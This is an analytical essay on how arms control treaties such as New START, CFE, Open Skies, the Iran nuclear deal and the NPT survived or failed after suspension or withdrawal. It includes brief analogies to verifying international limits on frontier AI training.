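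On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, stressing that it was not withdrawing. Russia gave formal notice a week later. The treaty had a withdrawal clause, which would have ended it three months after notice, but no suspension clause, so Russia had to rely on general treaty law. Its foreign ministry claimed that the United States had committed a material breach, and that American efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. The alleged breach was an old complaint about 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) explains that the United States had converted these so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, but Russia said it could not confirm the conversions.

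The United States rejected these claims and told Russia in March that the suspension was legally invalid. On this view, Russia was still bound, and every notification it failed to send was another violation. No court or arbitrator ruled on the question.

Putin's conditions for resuming participation in New START were mostly unrelated to the treaty. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and he wanted Britain and France included in future arms control talks. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage over the war. If she is right, the United States could have resolved every Russian complaint about launchers and visas without ending the suspension.

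The United States responded by stopping its twice-yearly data in March 2023 and its day-to-day notifications on 1 June, and described both steps as countermeasures. In May it still published its total figures, in the interest of transparency. Withholding data is easy to reverse, so these measures fit the legal rules on countermeasures well, but they did not get Russia to resume participation. Russia rejected an American request for an emergency session of the Commission in March 2023. In 2024 it still sent no data, admitted no inspectors and attended no sessions.

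Russia said it would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, even though it had suspended New START. Both agreements required such notices, so suspending New START did not end Russia's duty to give them. The two countries were still carrying out a range of Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risks after New START had expired, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

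Russia also promised to stay within the central limits until the treaty expired. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), the United States announced it was ready to do the same.

| Part of the treaty | When it stopped | Position when the treaty expired |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Both sides paused them in March 2020; Russia refused to restart them in August 2022 | None for almost six years |
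| Commission sessions | Russia called off the session of November 2022 | None since 2021 |
| Twice-yearly data | Russia's last figures were for September 2022; the United States stopped in March 2023 | No exchange |
| Notifications of movements and changes | Russia stopped in February 2023, the United States in June 2023 | No exchange |
| Notice of missile launches | Did not stop | Continued under the 1988 agreement |
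| Central limits | Both sides said they would keep them | No reliable check on warheads |

### What the United States could and could not certify

When the Senate approved New START, it required an annual report on whether Russia was complying. In its January 2025 report, the State Department could not certify that Russia had complied during 2024. It found that Russia had violated its obligations on inspections, sessions of the treaty's commission, notifications, data updates and telemetry.

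The State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

Russia's last declaration helps to explain the doubt. In September 2022 it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and 540 deployed missiles and bombers, well below the limit of 700. A single submarine returning from long-term maintenance with its missiles loaded could therefore have taken Russia over the warhead limit, unless it removed warheads elsewhere. Russia had to notify the United States of such changes before the suspension, but afterwards American analysts had to estimate them.

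American confidence that Russia was complying with the warhead limit seems to have fallen as the last declaration grew older. Before the suspension, the State Department thought Russia likely remained under the limit at the end of 2022. Two years later, it could no longer say that Russia had likely stayed under the limit for the whole year.

The State Department did not claim that inspections and data would have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads. It also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security or create a strategic imbalance. A few extra warheads make little difference between two countries that each deploy well over a thousand. Still, Russia could have eased American doubts with little effort. In December 2024 it repeated that it would stay within the limits, but it declined to discuss those doubts or provide any information about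 them.

### Why suspension did not save the treaty

New START was to last ten years, with an option to extend it for up to five more. The two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. Suspension did not change that date, and it covered almost three of the five added years.

The parties could have tried to amend the treaty, but an amendment would have needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which was unlikely while Russia was refusing inspections. In February 2023, even three leading Democratic senators who had supported arms control with Russia warned that compliance with New START would be critical to how the Senate considered any future treaty with Moscow.

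The other possibility was to replace the treaty. In August 2022 both governments had been prepared to commit to negotiating a replacement in a draft text for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Russia blocked the text for unrelated reasons. In June 2023 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered talks without preconditions, but Russia reportedly refused. Sarah Bidgood of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies had warned that the suspension would make the next treaty harder to negotiate, because it is easier to build on a working treaty than on one that is falling apart.

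For three years, until February 2026, Russia could have returned to the treaty by admitting inspectors, sending its data and attending the Commission, but it did not. Returning would not have required a new ratification.

### Russia's offer and the end of the limits

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States acted "in a similar spirit", according to Liang's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (2025). President Donald Trump first called this a good idea. But by January 2026 he had told the New York Times "If it expires, it expires" and said that a better agreement should probably include other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026).

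On the day New START expired, Trump wrote that nuclear experts should instead work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty." He called the old treaty badly negotiated and said Russia was "grossly" violating it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026). Russia said it had never received a formal answer through diplomatic channels.

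American opponents of New START's deployment limits had a serious argument against accepting Putin's offer to keep them for another year. They thought the limits prevented the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). China was never a party, and its arsenal had grown considerably since 2010. But John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that the two presidents could still choose to respect the limits, even though the law no longer allowed an extension. That would have given them more time to negotiate, although Putin's offer covered only the numerical limits and would not by itself have brought back inspections.

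The legal limits ended on 5 February, but Russia may have continued to observe them. The Russian foreign ministry said both countries were now free to choose their next steps. But on 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was still keeping the central limits and would do so only as long as the United States did not exceed them. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) also describes reported talks in Abu Dhabi about a six-month informal understanding. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

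Either side could abandon such restraint fairly quickly, because both have spare warheads that they can load onto existing missiles. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that loading as many as possible would roughly double both countries' strategic forces. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States ignored its offer and began to expand its arsenal. A few days later Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary for arms control, said the United States also had non-deployed nuclear capacity that the president could decide to use.

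Six months after the treaty expired, the United States was still refusing to discuss extending the limits under current conditions, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It is unclear whether both countries were still within the old limits in late 2026, because they had stopped exchanging the figures that would help to establish this.

### The three-power meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi also met Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day of their own talks there. Their joint statement with Putin, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. In the first, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985. In the second, they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear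 risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits on arsenals and no timetable for the dialogue.

The meeting may have made arms negotiations with China more likely. Xi did not repeat his country's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But his leaving it out of one statement is weak evidence that the policy has changed.

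In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the result useful but "woefully insufficient". He noted that the three countries had already held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. Jonathan Eyal of the London think-tank RUSI was more critical, saying that Trump had "gained a photo opportunity he didn't need", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

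The European Council on Foreign Relations' analysis includes a more ambitious option, in which the United States, Russia and China would voluntarily promise to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded all its launchers. But according to the analysis, the promise could become unstable without formal verification. The United States and Russia had already run into that problem while their treaty was in force.

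### The INF Treaty: suspension as a countdown

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations, citing a material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in response.

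Unlike Russia's suspension of New START, the American suspension of the INF Treaty came with a deadline. In principle this gave Russia a reason to destroy the disputed missiles within six months, since doing so would have kept the treaty in force. It did not, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. About two weeks later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, which the treaty would have banned.

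Russia then declared a moratorium, under which it would not deploy missiles of this kind in any region until similar American missiles appeared there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the missile that started the dispute. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia.

The moratorium formally lasted six years, but it does not seem to have restrained Russia much. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A government that promises only not to be the first to deploy a weapon can still develop and test it, and so be ready to deploy it when the promise ends. An AI pledge that covered the release of a model but not its training would have the same weakness.

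### SALT II: limits without a treaty in force

SALT II, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, is stronger evidence that restraint can survive without a binding treaty. President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never entered into force.

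The United States and the Soviet Union each said they would respect SALT II's main limits as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he continued the policy. In 1985 he decided to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over one of the treaty's limits. He also accused the Soviet Union of violations, including developing a prohibited new type of missile and encrypting too much of its telemetry. In May 1986 he announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of the limits by deploying another bomber armed with cruise missiles.

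The two countries had largely kept the limits for more than seven years, including after the end of 1985, when the treaty would have expired if it had been in force. However, the restraint consisted mostly of not adding weapons. The Soviet Union never made the reductions in missiles and bombers that ratification would have required.

SALT II was easier to keep informally than New START because it limited launchers and bombers, which are large and hard to hide. Each side could count the other's with its own satellites and other monitoring tools, known as national technical means. The treaty had no on-site inspections, so neither government could undermine verification by refusing to admit inspectors, though encrypted telemetry still caused disputes.

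### START II: one exit ends two treaties

START II shows how leaving one agreement can end another. The United States and Russia signed it in January 1993. It would have cut each side to 3,000–3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry more than one warhead. Because one incoming warhead can destroy all the warheads on such a missile, these missiles are attractive targets for a surprise attack, and their owner may feel pressure to launch them early in a crisis.

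When the Russian parliament approved START II in 2000, it tied the treaty to the future of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had not entered into force.

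Some of the planned reductions survived in a short treaty that the two presidents had signed in May 2002, which set a lower ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. It did not include the ban on multiple warheads, and Russia later built new land-based missiles that carry several.

The link was deliberate. Russia had long argued that a country with good missile defences could threaten a rival whose offensive missiles it had helped to reduce, and it still objected to American missile defence when New START expired. Linking two agreements can make a government think harder before it leaves the first. If it leaves anyway, as the United States did in 2002, both sides lose the second agreement too.

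### Was the suspended treaty worth keeping?

The best argument for Russia's suspension of New START is that withdrawal would probably have been worse. Before Putin's speech, American officials thought he might announce a complete withdrawal, which would have ended the treaty by about June 2023. Instead, both governments stayed publicly committed to the same ceilings until February 2026, and at the end of 2024 the United States still saw no large breach. Russia's foreign ministry defended keeping the limits on similar grounds, arguing that the core of the treaty still helped reduce risks to strategic stability.

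On the other reading, suspension made a serious loss look temporary. Russia stopped admitting inspectors and sending data but still benefited from the ceiling on American forces. Sullivan said American countermeasures would help keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to abide by. But the United States could not remove the main benefit, that ceiling, without giving Russia a reason to abandon its own. The violations accumulated, and Trump cited them when he rejected an extension.

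The restraint seems to have been real, at least on a large scale and until the end of 2024, but it is less clear how much of it was due to New START. Russia was fighting an expensive war, and in March 2023 the United States had only 1,419 deployed warheads, fewer than the treaty allowed. Both might have stayed near the old numbers without any treaty. But New START set a number for both to stay below, which Russia could still offer to keep to after the treaty ended. Without such a number, each government would have had to guess how much growth the other would tolerate.

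Russia could still legally resume the treaty, but this option was less useful than it appeared because Russia had tied its return to the war in Ukraine and the treaty's expiry date did not move. Suspension would have been more valuable with ten years left on the treaty, or if the two sides had kept the Commission meeting while they argued about inspections.

New START could also survive considerable doubt about compliance, because a small excess of warheads would not have changed the strategic balance. A limit on frontier AI might not, if a single prohibited training run could give a country an important lead. A complying government would then be much less reassured by a finding that its rival had probably done nothing "large-scale", and it might not wait three years to respond.

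## Can an agreement among several states continue without a major member?

New START had only two parties, so when Russia stopped cooperating, the United States had no other partner to continue with. When one state leaves an agreement among many, the others can continue without it if the agreement is still worth having. Governments have had to decide whether to do so under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

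### Conventional forces in Europe

Members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It limited the number of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, to make a surprise attack harder. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* puts the number of weapons the parties destroyed at between 50,000 and more than 70,000, depending on the period counted. Every year the parties exchanged figures on what they held and where, and inspected each other's bases to check the figures. Their officials discussed compliance in the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna.

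The treaty balanced two blocs, but one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved before the treaty entered into force in 1992. In 1999 the parties agreed on an adapted version with national ceilings. Russia ratified it, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December.

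The CFE Treaty let a party withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no clause on suspension. In a 2008 note, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia argued that the right to withdraw included the lesser right to suspend. The United States, Canada and Türkiye were among the parties that objected. They had the better case under the Vienna Convention, because without a suspension clause Russia needed the other parties' consent. Russia's argument has some practical appeal, since a state that suspends can return more easily than one that has withdrawn. But a state that withdraws also loses what the other parties provide, while Russia kept receiving their data for almost four years after suspending.

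Russia missed the annual data exchange for the first time in December 2007. Instead, it sent a less precise report on its forces to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It also stopped accepting inspections, after hosting roughly 50 a year, according to the magazine Arms Control Today. Its diplomats still attended the Joint Consultative Group.

### How the other 29 carried on

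In November 2011 the NATO members, Georgia and Moldova stopped giving Russia their data and notifications and stopped accepting Russian inspectors, but continued to do all of this for each other. In its note to the Dutch Treaty Database, Britain said it hoped this would encourage Russia to return. Britain, the United States and the Netherlands also promised in their notes to keep meeting all their obligations to the other parties. Britain and the United States specifically mentioned the ceilings on weapons, which no party could exceed with respect to Russia without also exceeding them with respect to everyone else.

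Russia left the Joint Consultative Group on 11 March 2015, after annexing Crimea. Its delegate called the meetings politically and practically pointless, and too expensive, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia asked Belarus to represent its interests in the group.

Most of the remaining parties were NATO members, which could learn about one another's forces in other ways. They still had good reasons to stay, because the treaty gave them data on Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova, and a right to inspect forces there. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023) describes this access as the most valuable part of the treaty. When Russia began to withdraw formally in May 2023, Alexander Graef observed that the other 29 members still spent a lot of energy on a "supposedly dead treaty",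 according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*.

Staying in the treaty also demanded little of the NATO parties, because its ceilings dated from the end of the Cold War and most of them would have stayed under the limits anyway. The Foreign Policy Research Institute noted that Germany could keep more than 4,000 battle tanks and had fewer than 350. In January 2007, the NATO parties together held 61,281 treaty-limited weapons, against a combined ceiling of 101,697, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*.

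### Why they stopped in 2023

Russia gave notice on 9 June 2023 that it would withdraw from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, citing NATO's expansion, particularly Finland's accession. It left the treaty on 7 November. Within hours, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary.

Russia's formal exit changed almost nothing in practice, because Russia had not carried out the treaty since 2007. The allies could have continued as before. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, called it unacceptable for the treaty to constrain NATO forces but not Russia's, which were fighting in Ukraine with the weapons it was meant to limit. But that imbalance had existed for sixteen years, so it cannot fully explain the suspension.

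The war had increased the disadvantages of staying in the CFE Treaty. NATO was moving troops and equipment to its eastern members, and the US State Department said suspension would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises, according to Giveh and Kimball (2023), in *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*. Poland was planning an army of 300,000, but a politically binding companion agreement from 1992 allowed it only 234,000 land-based personnel. Alexander Graef told Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty*, that Poland was the only country likely to come near the equipment ceilings. Those ceilings therefore still left room for nearly every country, though governments preparing for a possible war may not have wanted to test them.

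The treaty's benefits had also shrunk. Belarus had helped Russia invade Ukraine, and NATO governments were reluctant to accept its offers of inspections. The treaty forbade Belarus to pass the allies' data to Russia, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute had little doubt that the two countries were cooperating closely. Poland stopped applying parts of the treaty to Belarus in March 2023, and Belarus suspended the treaty with Poland and Czechia that October.

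The Institute's article still recommended keeping the treaty. It argued that without it, NATO members would lose useful information about six countries, and that inspectors' skills would be hard to rebuild after a war, when governments might need them again. These gains were fairly small in the short term. Germany told the Dutch Treaty Database that its obligations had become largely unilateral and "deprived of their most substantial reward".

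### What remained of the treaty

Most of the suspending governments relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground that the Vienna Convention makes hard to use. They cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine together with its exit from the treaty, and said that nobody in 1990 had foreseen one party invading another. No one challenged this claim. Portugal notified the other parties, received no objections in the three months it waited, and suspended the treaty at the end of February 2024.

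Germany instead cited extraordinary events that had harmed its supreme interests, which is the language of the withdrawal clause, and waited 150 days, the notice period for withdrawal. Russia had used a similar method in 2007. Germany's note had stronger facts behind it and also relied on changed circumstances. But several allies that had once objected to suspending a treaty without a suspension clause were now suspending one themselves.

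Belarus suspended the treaty entirely in June 2024, and Kazakhstan did so in December 2025. By then, 26 of the 29 remaining parties had told the depositary that they were suspending it, all except Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine. Ukraine had in practice stopped carrying out the treaty when Russia invaded in 2022. The treaty was meant to balance two alliances, but it formally remained in full operation mainly between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had fought each other as recently as 2023.

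Only Russia has left the CFE treaty. France, the United States and others said they suspended it rather than withdrawing so that they could resume it later. The Joint Consultative Group still met on 27 November 2023, when Norway's ambassador announced her country's suspension (Karlsen, *Statement on the Norwegian suspension of the CFE treaty*, 2023). Germany intends to respect its national ceilings voluntarily and is keeping its inspectors trained (German Federal Foreign Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)*, 2025). Germany gives up very little by respecting the ceilings and can stop at any time.

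### Open Skies without the United States and Russia

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in March 1992 and in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Officials from the observing and the observed country fly together, and any member can obtain the pictures. The treaty was most useful to countries without good spy satellites, because it gave them images that their allies and rivals accepted as genuine. By December 2021 the members had made more than 1,500 flights, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2021).

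In May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, saying that Russia was violating it. One complaint was that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. European governments shared that complaint but wanted to stay. They called the treaty "functioning and useful" in a joint statement, reproduced in *USA wollen aus weiterem Rüstungskontrollabkommen aussteigen* (2020) on the defence blog Augen geradeaus. In June, *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, warned that Russia could soon follow the Americans out.

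The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but the treaty was still useful to it because it could photograph American forces in Europe. That August, Russia had flown over Germany, including the American air base at Ramstein, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*.

Russia worried that American allies would fly over Russia and give the pictures to the United States, which would then have most of the benefits of membership without having to admit Russian aircraft. In November 2020 Russia proposed a rule against passing data to non-members, and the other members agreed to discuss it on 25 January. Just before Christmas, Russia demanded that they accept the rule in legally binding form by 1 January, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). They did not, and on 15 January Russia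 announced that it was starting to withdraw. Russia's concern was reasonable, but a government that wanted to settle it would probably have waited for the 25 January meeting.

Joe Biden became president five days later, and an American return to the treaty might have kept Russia in it. But Russia said it would not accept any special procedure to make a return easier, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. In May 2021 the Biden administration decided not to rejoin, and Russia left that December.

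The remaining members had already begun to plan for this. *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that Canada and Hungary, which keep the treaty's official records, called them to a videoconference in July 2021. All 32 stayed in the treaty. Their Open Skies Consultative Commission decides by consensus, so the departures arguably made its work easier. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* describes monthly plenary meetings, but the German government's *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026) mentions only three for 2025, in April, July and October. The members also held their fifth review conference that October. Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights in 2025 and lent its aircraft to other members. It is unclear how many flights the members have made in total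 since Russia left.

The Open Skies Treaty survives legally and institutionally, but it has lost most of its security value. Since Sweden joined NATO in 2024, 28 of the 32 members have been NATO allies. The exceptions are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. When Norwegian officers photograph Italy, they learn very little that Italy would not have told them. The flights do maintain crews, sensors and procedures that would be useful if Russia or the United States ever wanted to return, and they give members a lawful way to observe a crisis on another member's territory. Membership is a fairly light burden because the treaty does not limit members' forces, which probably explains why nobody has suspended it.

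### The Iran deal after the American exit

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 was a bargain between Iran and six powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and to keep only 300 kilograms of the enriched material in its usual gaseous form. Enrichment makes uranium suitable for reactor fuel or, if taken much further, for bombs. The deal was meant to lengthen Iran's *breakout time* from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb after it stopped complying. In return for these limits, the six powers lifted the sanctions they had imposed over Iran's nuclear programme.

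The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment, but Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed it and gave parts of it legal force. The European Union coordinated a Joint Commission of the participants, which dealt with disputes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked Iran's compliance.

President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and by November he had restored all the American sanctions the deal had lifted. The Joint Commission met without the Americans within weeks. Britain took over the American role in a working group helping to redesign Iran's Arak reactor so that it would produce less plutonium. For a year, IAEA inspectors went on reporting that Iran was within the main limits, so the other members still benefited from the deal even though Iran had lost the American sanctions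 relief.

Iran's benefit from the deal was trade, and the United States could take most of that trade away even after leaving it. US sanctions applied to foreign companies too, so a European firm that bought Iranian oil could lose access to American customers and dollar payments. Few firms thought business with Iran was worth that risk. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there in 2018. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day that spring to well under a million by the end of 2019.

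The European governments tried to make up for this. In August 2018 the European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but companies could say that they were leaving Iran for commercial reasons. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to support trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter to Iran, and a partner institution in Iran would arrange the matching payment there. INSTEX completed its only transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its shareholders decided to close it in 2023.

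The Europeans may have been too timid, as Iran complained. They could have bought oil through state bodies or paid Iran directly, though the United States might have punished those bodies too. But Iran needed private banks to risk their American business, and no government could order them to do that.

### Iran's stepwise breaches

On 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's announcement, Iran said it would begin to reduce its compliance, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its oil and banking trade. It then took a further step roughly every two months. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and then on enrichment. It began work on better centrifuges in September and resumed enrichment at the underground site of Fordow in November. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any operational limit. Iran described these steps as a lawful response to the other side's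 failure to meet its obligations, and promised to reverse them if sanctions relief returned.

At first, Iran could undo these steps by shipping out or diluting the extra uranium and dismantling the extra centrifuges, but its engineers kept what they had learned from running the more advanced machines. After passing a law in December 2020, Iran enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, that April. In February 2021 it also ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal.

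The Joint Commission kept meeting throughout. From April 2021 it hosted talks in Vienna about bringing the United States back. The Iranians refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between them. The talks failed in 2022, by which time the commission was functioning much better than the deal itself. But the talks would have been harder to start without a body whose members were already used to meeting.

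### How snapback worked

The negotiators had foreseen that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China might then veto new sanctions in the Security Council. They therefore wrote a *snapback* procedure into the deal and Resolution 2231. It would bring back the old UN sanctions automatically unless the Council decided otherwise:

1. A participant that believed Iran was breaking the deal took its complaint to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. The members could extend the time by consensus.
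2. Any participant could then refer the complaint to the foreign ministers for another 15 days. Either side of the dispute could also ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion, alongside the ministers' review or in place of it.
3. The Joint Commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining state was still unsatisfied and thought the breach amounted to "significant non-performance", it could notify the Security Council.
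5. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the lifting of sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
6. If the Council had not adopted such a resolution when the 30 days ran out, the old sanctions resolutions applied again.

The whole process could take as little as 65 days. A permanent member normally uses its veto to prevent sanctions, but in step 5 it could restore them by vetoing the resolution that would have kept them lifted. Russia and China accepted this only for a limited time, and the power was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

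The procedure had no judge, and the complaining state decided whether the breach was significant. Iran had no equivalent remedy. If the other side failed to perform, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but its only final recourse was to stop keeping its own promises.

The United States was the first to try snapback, in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost no other country applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

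### The disputed snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany had begun the dispute process in January 2020 but held back from the later steps while they negotiated. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran then restricted inspections further, and according to the German government, nobody outside the country could account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

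The three governments notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voting for it. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months. On 28 September six older resolutions, which included a complete ban on enrichment, came back into force.

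Iran, Russia and China said the snapback was invalid. They argued that the Europeans could not use the deal's remedies because they had broken it themselves, by failing to deliver the promised trade and by keeping some sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023. They also said the Europeans had never properly completed the dispute process they began in 2020. The German government maintains that the Europeans went through every required step without success.

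The Europeans have the stronger case on the text, because they had never left the deal and the resolution made the result automatic once a participant had notified the Council. The complaint about the unfinished dispute process deserves more attention. The deal required a complaining state to describe its efforts to exhaust that process, and the negotiators did not envision a case staying open for more than five years. A court is unlikely to decide the matter.

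Snapback legally restored sanctions for the governments that accepted it, but it could not make Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered void. It also ended the deal. On 18 October Iran declared all the deal's restrictions over, and at the end of the year the IAEA still lacked access to the bombed sites. The Europeans had restored the sanctions, but by then Iran had abandoned nearly all the commitments it had made in return for sanctions relief.

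### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five countries may have nuclear weapons for the time being, and all other parties promise not to acquire them. North Korea joined in 1985. In early 1993, the IAEA suspected it of making more plutonium than it had declared and demanded to inspect two sites that North Korea wanted to keep closed.

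On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X allows a country to leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The country must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it called the IAEA's bias.

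The three months gave diplomats time to negotiate. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea and the United States issued a joint statement in New York in which North Korea said it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. In October 1994 it agreed to remain a party to the treaty and to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors.

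That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It said it had already given all but one day of the required notice in 1993.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state can suspend its notice of withdrawal and later count the days that had already run. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect but does not mention suspending one. If the 1993 statement amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give notice again and could not have left before April 2003. Some governments hold that it has never left, because it did not give proper notice or adequate reasons. Others argue that a state should not escape responsibility for its violations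 by withdrawing, but it remains responsible for them even if its withdrawal is valid.

The other parties have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. At their next meeting, in the spring of 2003, the chairman said he would keep North Korea's nameplate himself and did not open a debate on the country's status. Later chairs did much the same. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty. The first demand can suggest that North Korea was still a party, and the second that it had left.

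This ambiguity has been useful. The other parties would have confirmed that a country can accept civilian nuclear help as a member, build up its expertise and then leave on short notice if they had found that North Korea was out. They would have had to explain how they planned to deal with a party that was testing bombs if they had found that it was still a member. The ambiguity also let North Korea promise in 2005 to return to the treaty without admitting that its exit had been unlawful, though it did not keep that promise.

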